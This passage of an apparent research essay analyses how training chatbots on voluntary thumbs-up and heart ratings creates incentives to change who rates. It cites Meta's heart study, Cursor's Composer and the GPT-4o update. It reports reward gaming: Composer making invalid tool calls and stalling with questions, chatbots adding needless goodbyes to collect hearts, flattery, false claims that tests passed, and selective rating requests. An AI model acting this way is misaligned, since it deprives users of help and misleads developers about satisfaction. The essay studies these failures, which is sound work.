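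In the example, the average rating is (14 − 18)/32, or −0.125. If the baseline is fixed at that value, each thumbs-up contributes 1.125, each thumbs-down contributes −0.875, and the total starts at zero. Raising satisfaction to 80% brings the total to 7.5. Changing who rates, either by halving the complaints or by getting more satisfied users to rate, brings it to 7.9, which is more than the real improvement achieves.

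A baseline that is learned during training moves as the ratings change. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, worked out what happens in a similar case that has nothing to do with user ratings. They trained language models on coding and mathematics, where some responses run into a length limit before they finish, and developers sometimes leave these truncated responses out of training. Applied to ratings, their algebra splits the expected update, divided by the share of conversations with a rating, into two parts:

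change in the average rating + (average rating − b) × change in the logarithm of the share rated

If the baseline always equals the average rating, the second part is zero and training raises the average among people who rate. That average rises and falls with the positive share, so the last column of the table shows the incentive. Training also favours more ratings of any kind if the baseline is below the average, and fewer if it is above.

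In one run on coding problems, Zhou and colleagues left truncated responses out of both the policy updates and the baseline. The average reward of finished responses rose, but the share of truncated responses approached 100% and the average reward over all responses stayed low. Including truncated responses in the baseline but not in the policy updates made training more stable and reduced truncation overall, though it still spiked late in the run.

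That remedy doesn't carry over easily to ratings. A truncated response still has a score, usually a poor one, that can go into the baseline, but an unrated conversation has none. The developer would have to make one up, which again means choosing c.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) divides the reward on a similar task into the chance of finishing and the accuracy of finished answers, much as qs divides into propensity and satisfaction. At the start of one run, about 40% of responses were truncated. Training first reduced the truncation, and the accuracy of finished answers began to improve only after about a hundred steps. The developers tried leaving truncated responses out but found that counting them as failures worked well. That makes sense for an unfinished proof, but most unrated conversations aren't failures.

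Discarding examples has also caused problems in a live product. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor at first dropped examples in which its coding agent, Composer, made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to run a command. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably have failed, because the dropped examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. It could do this because an invalid call is visible in the log and clearly bad, whereas the log doesn't show whether a user who left without rating was satisfied.

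More data won't correct the choice between two responses if the learner compares only their ratings. Suppose one response performs like the second row of the table, with 80% satisfaction and a positive share of 57%, and another like the third row, with 70% and 61%. A learner that picks the higher positive share will settle on the worse response, and 100 fewer users will be satisfied in every thousand conversations for as long as it runs. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for algorithms that repeatedly choose among options and only sometimes see the outcome. Even when a recorded variable fully explains why outcomes are missing, any algorithm that ignores that variable can face a case where its losses grow in proportion to the number of choices it makes, whereas a learning algorithm should normally lose less per choice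 as it gains experience.

### Reward models and training without live users

The policy described so far learns from users as they react. If it is instead trained with a reward model built from old ratings, no user is present during training for it to influence. The incentive remains, though, because the reward model learns how likely users are to rate as well as how satisfied they are.

A reward model that predicts thumbs-up, like Meta's heart model, estimates qs for each kind of response. Suppose a plain style of reply satisfies 80% of users, and 1% of those satisfied users give a thumbs-up. A warmer style satisfies 60%, and 3% of those give a thumbs-up. An accurate reward model will predict a thumbs-up rate of 0.8% for the plain style and 1.8% for the warmer one. More data would only make these estimates more precise. A policy trained on the model's scores will move towards the warmer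 style, although it satisfies fewer users.

If satisfied users were equally likely to rate every kind of response, all scores would be too low by the same factor, but the best response would still rank first. Wang and colleagues point out that standard methods for learning from positive and unlabelled examples typically rely on an assumption like this, which fails when some responses are more likely than others to draw a reaction.

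Training the reward model only on rated conversations, to tell thumbs-up from thumbs-down, doesn't solve this either, because the model then estimates the share of ratings that are positive for each kind of response, and that share depends on the ratio s/d.

A reward model can only learn influences on the propensity to rate that show up in the conversation text. If people rate more when they are in a bad mood, and nothing in the conversation reveals their mood, the effect averages out. The model can easily learn the effect of a cheerful farewell, because the farewell is in the text. A fixed reward model also goes out of date. If users get tired of being asked for a thumbs-up, live ratings will eventually reflect that, but a reward model trained before then will keep giving those requests high scores.

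### One response and a whole conversation

When the reward covers a single response, the policy can affect who rates only through what that response contains, for example by sounding friendlier or ending with a question that invites a correction. When the reward covers a whole conversation, training also affects when the policy asks for a rating, attempts something difficult or stops.

The model can produce the last row of the table just by choosing when to ask for a rating. Suppose 350 of the 700 satisfied users write something like "thanks, that worked". If the model asks only those 350, and the request doubles their chance of rating from 2% to 4%, they give 14 thumbs-up and the other satisfied users give 7, for a total of 21, though no more users are satisfied. The thumbs-down stay at 18 because the model doesn't ask anyone who sounds annoyed.

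Asking users for ratings isn't suspicious in itself. The monitored problems in *Beyond Optimism* can include an "ask" action that lets an agent find out how well it is doing. Asking can be worthwhile there despite its drawbacks, because the answer helps the agent choose better actions later. When ratings are themselves the reward, a request can increase the reward even if the developer learns nothing from the answer.

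Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Jackson and colleagues say that it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are often useful, but this reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking them, and the share of responses with edits was falling sharply until the company changed the reward. A chatbot rewarded for the whole conversation could similarly gain by saying goodbye while the user is still pleased, before a harder question comes up.

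Dissatisfied users are also less likely to come back, which matters over several weeks. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) calculates the resulting error in a survey of an assistant's active users. If 70% of users are satisfied, and 80% of the satisfied and 70% of the dissatisfied return, about 73% of the users surveyed will be satisfied. The error is small, and the paper describes the measured difference in return rates as fairly small. But a reward based on such a survey would rise slightly whenever unhappy users left for good.

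### Where the argument could fail

A model has an incentive to influence who rates if its behaviour can change how likely users are to rate, independently of how satisfied they are, if its reward depends on that likelihood, and if no other reward cancels the gain. All three conditions are open to dispute.

Behaviour may affect users' propensity to rate mostly through their satisfaction. The example treats satisfaction as yes or no, but it comes in degrees, and LaunchCast's listeners said they were more likely to rate songs they loved than songs they merely liked. If s rises from 2% to 3%, some pleased users may have become delighted, and if d falls by half, some furious users may have become only a little disappointed. These would be real improvements, and a reward that rose with them would be working as intended.

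This objection is partly right, so a change in propensity isn't proof of manipulation. But the premise only requires that *some* behaviour changes who rates without making anyone happier, and a simple request can do that. In October 2019, Steam began asking players whether they wanted to review a game, apparently once they had played for about three hours. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used 21.6 million reviews of 315 games to compare reviews from just above and just below that point, before and after the change. The number of reviews just above it rose to 4.25 times the number just below, and the gap in the positive share between the two groups grew by 6.6 percentage points, although the prompt hadn't improved the games. These figures won't transfer to chatbots, because the prompt came from the store and not from a model, and it reached people who had liked a game enough to play for three hours. In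 Meta's data, though, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, even though few people use a chatbot for the goodbye.

A developer might instead choose a reward that doesn't depend on propensity. The positive share meets that condition only if s and d always change by the same factor. Steam's prompt raised the share even though it didn't single out happy players. Correcting the reward with the true propensities for each response would remove this dependence and make the premise false, but developers may not be able to estimate those propensities well enough.

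Even with a perfect reward, training may not be neutral about who rates. Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?*, studied recommendation algorithms whose objective fully matches what users want but which receive feedback on some items more often than on others. They compared several algorithms that all learn to choose well in the long run, and proved that when users become more likely to respond to an item, some show it more often, some show it less often and some hardly change. For example, an algorithm that repeats an item until somebody reacts will show rarely rated items more. This is a side effect of learning and not an incentive in the sense used here, because the change doesn't raise the reward. Fixing the reward formula therefore won't necessarily stop a system from favouring content that gets reactions.

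The remaining objection is that no developer trains a chatbot on user ratings alone. Developers combine ratings with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and often with the drift penalty described earlier. Suppose the total reward is H + λF, where F comes from ratings, λ is its weight and H is everything else. A behaviour that raises F but lowers H then increases the total only if λ times the rise in F exceeds the fall in H. A model that bullied users into silence would presumably lose far more in H than it gained in λF.

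That should rule out crude tactics. Subtle ones may go almost unpenalised, because a friendly last line or a well-timed request for a thumbs-up is unlikely to lower a helpfulness reward much. The drift penalty limits how much the model changes, whether the change is good or bad. Adding a new reward can also weaken the influence of existing ones. OpenAI believes the combined changes in its April 2025 update, which included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). At Meta, goodbyes became more common despite separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

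Jackson and colleagues make a more optimistic case for training on live users. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real people trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each attempt to game the reward works like a bug report. This is persuasive when users can see the problem and their reaction reaches the log. It is much less persuasive when the model's behaviour stops users from reacting, for example by talking them out of complaining. Cursor noticed the missing edits by monitoring how often the model edited code, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

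Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that training a system to maximise a reward gives it an incentive to influence the source of that reward. The simulated users in their experiments did not choose whether to give feedback, so the experiments tested whether a model learns to change the feedback people give. A model could also increase its reward by changing who gives feedback, even when every rating is sincere.

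A model may not learn this behaviour, because it has to produce it occasionally before training can reinforce it, and ratings are so rare that the signal is noisy. In the example, a company comparing two versions on net thumbs would need about 2,700 conversations with each before the gain from halving complaints was twice its standard error, and about 3,750 to detect the real improvement just as clearly. Noise therefore doesn't prevent the problem in this example, because any company with enough ratings to learn from the real improvement also has enough to learn from the missing complaints.

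## What counts as influencing whether a user rates

Complaints can fall because users have less to complain about or because something discouraged them from complaining. We can distinguish these causes by comparing two ways the model might behave for the same user and request. If she would be equally satisfied either way but her chance of leaving a rating differs, the model's behaviour influences whether she rates.

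In symbols, let Y(a) be her satisfaction if the model behaves in way a, and let R(a) be 1 if she would then leave a rating. Switching from a to b influences whether she rates if

Y(a) = Y(b) but P(R(a) = 1) ≠ P(R(b) = 1)

Her satisfaction has to match in degree, because a model that turns a mildly pleased user into a delighted one has done something useful.

The comparison must also be for the same user. The propensities s and d in the reward formulas are averages over groups of users, so they can change when the members of those groups change. Suppose a model satisfies 500 users who each have a 4% chance of rating when satisfied. A better version also satisfies 500 other users, whose chance is 1%. The average propensity of satisfied users falls from 4% to 2.5%, though no user has become less willing to rate.

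### Four groups of users

When a company replaces an old version of a model with a new one, some users would leave a rating with either version, some only with the old one, some only with the new one, and some with neither. Statisticians call these groups principal strata. Nobody can observe which group a user belongs to, because she talks to only one version at a time.

In this invented example, 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 300 are not, whichever version they get.

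| Would rate under | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Only the old version | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Only the new version | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Neither version | 681 | 281 | 962 |

The old version gets 14 thumbs-up and 18 thumbs-down, as in the earlier examples, and the new one gets 17 and 9. The positive share rises from 44% to 65%. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, the average rating rises from −0.13 to 0.31. No user has changed her opinion. The 20 people who rate either way are 60% positive under both versions, so the whole increase comes from losing 12 mostly unhappy raters and gaining 6 mostly happy ones.

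A real improvement could produce the same log. If the new version had satisfied 850 users, and the propensities had stayed at 2% and 6%, it would also have received 17 thumbs-up and 9 thumbs-down. An A/B test based only on ratings therefore can't distinguish a real improvement from a change in who rates. The number of ratings doesn't help much either, because it falls by only six although 18 people have changed whether they rate.

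Even if two versions were identical, some users would rate with one and not the other, because whether a person taps a button on a given day is partly luck. But the raters gained and lost by luck would have the same opinions on average, so the share of positive ratings would not move in any consistent direction. The test therefore compares a user's chance of rating under each version, not whether she happened to rate on one occasion.

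### Help, flattery and false reports

Suppose the new version fixes a bug that the old one couldn't. The fix makes the dissatisfied programmer satisfied, so her chance of rating may drop from 6% to 2%. Under the test, this drop does not count as influencing whether she rates, because her satisfaction has changed too.

Flattery can raise ratings without changing who gives them. If a model flatters a user who rates almost every response, and she gives a thumbs-up instead of a thumbs-down, the flattery has changed her rating but not her decision to rate. It has also made her more satisfied, even though the response is no more useful to her.

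A false report can have the same effect. When a coding assistant wrongly says that all the tests passed, the user will be satisfied until she runs them herself. If the company asked her for a rating before then, she would honestly give a good one.

Getting an answer from every user would therefore remove any influence on who rates, but it would leave flattery and deception untouched.

One sentence can do several of these things at once. "You obviously know this field, so I'd love a rating from you" flatters the user and also prompts her to rate. An apology may leave an annoyed user a little happier and also make a thumbs-down feel unkind. A change in how likely she is to rate counts as influence on whether she rates only to the extent that her improved opinion doesn't explain it.

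### Present, revealed and pursued

A behaviour can influence who rates even if training never reinforces it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) offer terms for distinguishing influence from reinforcement. They study algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict.

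In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. The incentive derived from the reward formulas is of the first kind.

The training method affects whether an incentive is revealed. Suppose a chatbot could get more hearts at the end of long conversations by being chatty from the start. If training credits each response only with the heart on that response, early chattiness gets no credit for later hearts, and the incentive stays hidden. Krueger and colleagues call such a learner myopic. But a company might also train several versions and keep the one with the most hearts. This selection counts hearts from the whole conversation, so it can reveal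 the incentive even though the reward formula is the same. In simple experiments, Krueger and colleagues found that adding such a selection step sometimes changed what a learner did.

Myopic training gives no protection when the payoff is immediate, as when the last line of a response asks for a thumbs-up.

Inferring a model's incentives from its behaviour is also hard. A model may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it had too little data or because other rewards outweighed the incentive, so good behaviour doesn't prove that the incentive is hidden. Bad behaviour may also have a cause other than ratings. For example, a chatbot may have picked up warm goodbyes from the human conversations in its original training data. A developer would need to compare the chatbot with a version trained without the ratings to tell whether they caused the behaviour.

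Removing a model's incentive to change who rates is different from prohibiting it from doing so. The model will still change who rates at times, perhaps just by having a friendly tone, but training on ratings will not push it further in that direction. Krueger and colleagues draw this distinction for changes in people's preferences. They also don't regard every change an algorithm makes to its own data as bad. A collision-warning system is supposed to make its own predictions wrong by getting drivers to brake.

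### Which kinds of influence are objectionable

A chatbot that asks every user for a rating clearly influences who rates, because some people who would not have rated now do. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the request raises the propensity to rate by two percentage points for both groups, to 4% for satisfied users and 8% for dissatisfied users. The company then gets 28 thumbs-up and 24 thumbs-down, so the positive share rises from 44% to 54%, which is closer to the true 70%. This influence is largely unobjectionable, apart from the annoyance of being asked.

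In the earlier example, asking only the users who say thanks gave 21 thumbs-up and 18 thumbs-down, which is also 54%. So we can't object that it always makes the estimate worse. But the two methods give different results as requests become more persuasive. If the company asked every user and they all answered, the thumbs-up share would be exactly 70%. If it asked only the 350 thankful users and they all answered, it would have 357 thumbs-up and 18 thumbs-down, or 95%.

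Selectively asking users for ratings is objectionable when the model chooses whom to ask based on the answer it expects and the company then treats the answers as a measure of satisfaction. The thankful users lose only a moment of their time, but the practice harms dissatisfied users because their complaints carry less weight in decisions about the product.

Ending a chat early on a warm note is harder to judge because it depends on what the user still wanted. If she has what she came for, a friendly goodbye that prompts a heart does her no harm, though it makes hearts a less reliable measure. If she was about to ask a harder question, the goodbye is worse because she also misses help she would have had. The test alone doesn't separate the two cases, since she may be equally happy with the conversation so far in both.

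Suppose a user asks for a refund and the chatbot makes her repeat the details until she gives up and closes the window. She is probably angrier than when she started, so her satisfaction hasn't stayed fixed. But if angrier people are more likely to rate, as in these examples, her anger should have made a thumbs-down more likely. When satisfaction and complaints both fall, something else must be stopping people from rating, and here it is exhaustion. This is the worst of these cases because the chatbot harms the user and also deprives the developer of evidence of that harm.

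A chatbot can also single out unhappy users for good reasons. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding" chatbot that collects training examples from its conversations. It predicts the user's satisfaction, from 0 to 1, based on the recent conversation, including her reply to its last message. If the prediction is below 0.5, the chatbot apologises and asks, "What should I have said instead?" Otherwise it continues the conversation, and the user's messages become examples for it to imitate.

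The researchers trained the satisfaction predictor on crowdworkers' scores, from one to five, for individual responses. Once the chatbot was in use, it asked only for written corrections, and the researchers collected 62,000 of them from crowdworkers. In a random sample of 200 corrections, just over half were sentences the chatbot could have used word for word.

This design deliberately influences who gives feedback by choosing whom to ask based on their expected opinion, as does the chatbot that waits for thanks. It is unobjectionable because Hancock and colleagues used the corrections to teach the chatbot better replies, not to measure satisfaction, and unhappy users are the right people to ask about what went wrong. A company that estimated satisfaction from their answers would get a figure that was far too low, and it would still miss displeased users whose politeness led the predictor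 to classify them as satisfied. If it also penalized the chatbot for each correction, the chatbot would have an incentive to keep predicted satisfaction just above 0.5 so that it never had to ask for feedback.

None of these judgements depends on what the model intended. If users give up before complaining, the developer loses the same complaints whether the model planned it or training reinforced replies after which users tended to say nothing. A developer can measure the effect on ratings, but a model's intention, if it has one, is much harder to establish. Intention could still help predict what the model does next, because a model that was deliberately avoiding complaints might look for another way to do so after the developer blocked the first.

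### Asking only happy customers

Businesses were choosing which customers to ask for reviews long before chatbots. A hotel that sends a review link only to guests who enjoyed their stay can improve its score without changing anyone's opinion. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, considers this potentially deceptive, but none of its rules specifically bans it.

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) give the example of a marketer who asks recent buyers for feedback, then invites only the very pleased ones to post public reviews. This may be unfair or deceptive if it makes the posted reviews substantially more positive than they would otherwise have been. Inviting all recent buyers would be fine, even if the marketer said it hoped for positive reviews. Like the test for chatbots, this standard compares what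 happened with what would have happened otherwise, and it doesn't require an intention to mislead. The guides warn more generally against actions that "have the effect of distorting" what consumers think of a product.

These guides explain how the FTC interprets the FTC Act. A business that ignores them breaks the law only if its conduct violates the Act itself.

The FTC's rule on consumer reviews, by contrast, is binding and took full effect in October 2024. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) reproduces the rule and gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. Businesses may not offer rewards for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. Nobody may use intimidation or groundless legal threats to prevent a bad review. A business may not hide negative reviews on its website while presenting the rest as most or all of the reviews it received.

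That last ban covers reviews that customers have already submitted, not the choice of whom to ask. In answers to businesses' questions, FTC staff confirm that the rule does not specifically prohibit requesting reviews only from customers who seem happy, but warn that the practice could violate the FTC Act. These answers are not definitive. Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026) reports that the Department of Justice and the Illinois attorney general filed a complaint against Premium Home Service in May 2026, alleging violations of the rule and two other laws.

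Google's and Apple's policies go further in some respects. They aren't law, but a business that breaks them can lose its reviews or its place on the platform. Google's *Prohibited & restricted content* policy for Google Maps bars merchants from discouraging negative reviews or selectively asking for positive ones. It also bans incentives for any review, whereas the FTC's rule permits them if they don't depend on what the review says. Google also tells Android developers not to ask questions such as "Do you like the app?" before showing the rating card, so an app can't easily send only the users who like it to the store.

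Apple objects to developers filtering users by opinion, but it recommends timing rating requests in a way that does some of that filtering. Under its *App Review Guidelines*, developers who inflate an app's chart ranking with "filtered" feedback risk expulsion from its developer programme, and all developers must use Apple's standard review prompt instead of designing their own. *Ratings, reviews, and responses*, Apple's page of advice for developers, recommends asking for a rating when users are most likely to feel satisfied, such as when they have just completed a level. A player who gave up on the level never sees that request. A chatbot that waits for a "thank you" before asking for a rating would be following the same advice.

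The FTC's rule does not cover ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chatbot, because it defines a consumer review as an evaluation published on a website or platform that displays such evaluations. A company that advertised its share of thumbs-up ratings would face more legal risk, because the FTC's endorsement guides treat a consumer poll in an advertisement as a claim about what ordinary customers can expect. If the ratings stay inside the company, they first mislead the developer, who may then use them to train the next version.

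## What happened when models were trained on voluntary feedback

A reward formula can show that a model would get more reward by changing who rates, but not whether the model learns to do so in training. Few companies have published what happened when they trained a model on ratings. Meta's study of heart reactions is the most detailed account, and its clearest evidence is about when people rate.

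### Hearts and goodbyes

Users give a heart in Meta's chatbot by pressing and holding a message and picking the emoji. Han and colleagues found that these rare reactions clustered in a few kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations and personal writing. People often used a heart to end a chat warmly.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot 8 to 14 days later. An increase of ten percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. But enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and stay longer, so getting more hearts from the same people might not keep them.

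The reward model was good at predicting hearts. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often live users gave hearts. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users rarely react warmly to a refusal.

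Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger model. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses, and training made it more likely to produce the one with the highest score. The score weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three versions, and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the live test, they randomly assigned each user to one of the versions.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
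|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. The 28% increase is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million prompts. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, but the test assigned users rather than prompts, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. If the true standard error were 10% larger, the smaller increase would no longer be statistically significant.

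Both versions with a heart reward also ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question. In one example, a user greets the chatbot. The baseline model greets her back and asks how she is, while a response with a higher heart score says it was nice chatting and wishes her a wonderful day. The version with the largest heart weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

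The three versions differed only in the weight of the heart reward, so that reward caused these changes. "Bye" became more common as the weight increased. This is expected because goodbyes received twice the usual share of hearts in the reward model's training data.

The other rewards may have done little to stop this because each had its own set of prompts. The heart model scored responses to ordinary user prompts, and the helpfulness model scored responses to a different set. So a response with a needless goodbye could score highest among four responses to a user prompt, apparently without the helpfulness model ever scoring it.

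### What the extra hearts could mean

More hearts could mean that more users were satisfied or that satisfied users were more likely to tap the heart. If half of the users were satisfied at first, the 28% increase could mean that satisfaction rose to 64%, or that it fell to 45% while satisfied users became 42% more likely to tap the heart. If more than 78% of users were satisfied at first, higher satisfaction can't explain the whole increase, because it would have to exceed 100%. The live test had no separate measure of satisfaction that could distinguish between these explanations.

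Another possible explanation is that Han and colleagues divided the number of hearts by the number of prompts, so shorter conversations could raise the rate even if the same share of conversations ended with a heart. Suppose conversations average ten prompts and 1% of conversations end with a heart, which gives a rate of 0.1% per prompt. If the model ends conversations after eight prompts on average and 1% still end with a heart, the rate rises to 0.125%, an increase of 25%. A model that closes conversations early could produce most of Meta's increase this way. The published results don't include conversation length, so they don't show whether this happened.

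The goodbyes probably account for little of the increase. Per million responses, the version with the largest heart weight produced about 20,800 more responses with "bye" than the baseline. If each was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would have added about 21 hearts, out of a total increase of 280. Even 21 may be too many, since people who say goodbye at the end of a good conversation may give a heart because the conversation went well, and a farewell to someone who has just said hello won't have the same effect. The policy was trained against the reward model's predictions, so it could learn to say goodbye even if real users didn't give more hearts for it.

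Most of the extra hearts must therefore have come from something else. Han and colleagues think the main change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and a sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. Their average length hardly changed. Heart rates rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may want a warmer tone. Some of the increase may well reflect greater satisfaction.

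The drop in helpfulness doesn't rule that out. Han and colleagues report a drop of 4% for the smaller weight and 16% for the larger one, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. The helpfulness model was trained on pairs of responses that annotators had compared, so the difference between two scores corresponds to the odds that annotators would prefer one response to the other. If the published scores are on that original scale, annotators would prefer, about 56% of the time, the baseline's response to one from the version that weighted hearts most. That is a noticeable loss, but it reflects the standards of trained annotators, which may differ from those of someone chatting for company.

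### Late ratings in Meta's character chatbots

A second Meta team also found that ratings cluster at the end of conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained small models to predict reactions to a response, including hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user replied within ten minutes. The team concluded that these small models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

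Models that predicted thumbs-up preferred long answers over clarifying questions, partly because users often gave no thumbs-up to an early question and reacted only to the concrete answer at the end. In an invented example, a chatbot that answers at once satisfies 60% of users, and one that first asks a question satisfies 80%. If 2% of satisfied users give the final answer a thumbs-up, that answer gets one in 1.6% of conversations when the chatbot asks first and 1.2% when it answers at once. But the question itself may get a thumbs-up only 0.1% of the time. If training credits each response only with its own thumbs-up, it will favour answering at once, although fewer users end up satisfied.

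Cursor's Composer, by contrast, learned to ask too many clarifying questions. A reward can encourage or discourage questions, depending on where in the conversation it counts users' reactions.

Nie and colleagues also found that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common. This matches what Han and colleagues found with hearts in a different product.

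The remaining problems came from the conversation before the response. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score a response by recognising the use instead of judging the quality. Reward models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. Neither shortcut matters much when training compares several responses to the same conversation, because the responses share a history. Both would matter more if the model could affect that history, for example by steering a user towards flirtation or cheering them up before a difficult answer.

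These findings are about reward models. Nie and colleagues give no figures for the biases. They also don't describe a chatbot that learned to exploit them, so their work shows only that the incentive was present.

The team kept predictions of two of the signals, thumbs-up and quick replies, for a more limited use as extra scores in rejection sampling. In this method, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system picks the best, and the chat model learns to imitate it. This still favours responses that attract thumbs-up, but the chat model can only move towards responses that some candidate model already produces. The two signals may also partly offset each other, since a needless goodbye could earn a thumbs-up but would make a quick reply less likely.

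Version 12 of the model did badly after release. Compared with the previous version, the number of days people used it barely changed (+0.05%), and the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to a reward model that had overfitted to user traffic. A reward model trained on conversations from the public product gave the higher score to version 12's responses 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons, not from thumbs ratings. The team cites the failure as a further reason to keep user signals out of direct reinforcement learning, but doesn't say that thumbs ratings caused it.

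A separate experiment from the same project shows why it is hard to trace a model's habits to its reward. The team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not directly increase the reward. After 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per response had still risen from 0.2 to 0.48, because the model imitated the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Goodbyes could spread in a similar way. Meta's heart study had a baseline without a heart reward, so its conclusion about goodbyes is much stronger than one based on a simple before-and-after comparison.

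### GPT-4o and thumbs-up data

The best-known failure involving user ratings is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI believes that the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably worsened the model's sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable responses. But the update also included changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

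The explanation is also about flattery, not about who rated, so the same failure could have happened if every user had rated every response.

Self-selection may have made the sycophancy worse. Users who enjoy agreement might rate more often than those who find it irritating, or irritated users might leave without rating. This is only a possibility, because OpenAI's account doesn't say how often users rated or how raters differed from other users. Nie and colleagues connect the episode to thumbs-up ratings at the end of conversations, but OpenAI doesn't say when users gave their ratings.

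The episode is better evidence about decisions based on ratings. Before the release, the model did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early test for users who want to give direct feedback. Those volunteers could spot problems that don't show up in a thumbs-up count, but they are even more self-selected than people who tap a button, so their average opinion would be a poor estimate of what other users think.

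### Users who stop coming back

A model can also change its ratings by changing who remains a user. The engagement measures in *CharacterFlywheel* show how this could go unnoticed. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all during the test week, so it would rise if light users left, even if nobody used the product more. The team also measured breadth, which reflects how many days people used the product and would fall if light users left. Both measures rose in versions 11 and 14, so the loss of light users can't fully explain the increase in depth.

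Krueger and colleagues studied users leaving a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and the recommender chooses an article for the top of the page. The user then clicks on an article according to her interests. Users of her type then become more or less likely to use the service, depending on how much they like the top article, and become more interested in articles of that kind. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

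Ordinary training rewards the recommender only for predicting the current click, which should hide the benefit of having a more predictable audience. The researchers tested whether selecting the most accurate recommenders would reveal that benefit. They ran 20 recommenders side by side, each with its own copy of the service. In some runs, they replaced the least accurate fifth every ten steps with copies of the most accurate fifth.

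With this selection, accuracy improved faster, and both the mix of users and their interests changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience. Recommenders that underwent selection changed the audience more than others with the same accuracy when that accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

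The researchers built audience change into the simulation, so we can't use it to determine whether a real service would drive people away. It does show that selection can speed up the change even when the measure of success stays the same. A chatbot company that trains several versions and keeps the best-rated one is making a similar selection.

The result applies only indirectly to ratings. Everyone who visits the simulated service clicks on something, so the simulation covers users leaving but not users deciding whether to rate. It also rewards predictable clicks, whereas a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings would get more reward by keeping users who are easily pleased and quick to give a thumbs-up.

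Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner from one copy of the environment to another during training. If a learner changes its environment for its own future benefit, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit instead.

The first tests were very simple. In one, an agent repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns it a full point more in the next. An agent that maximises only its current reward should defect, so cooperation is a sign that it has learned to give up reward now for more later. Agents almost always defected when trained without a selection step, but often cooperated when trained with selection and a large population, even though the rewards were the same in both cases.

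Context swapping brought cooperation back down to almost the original level. But in small populations with very frequent selection, agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. The method also worked on a simple prediction task.

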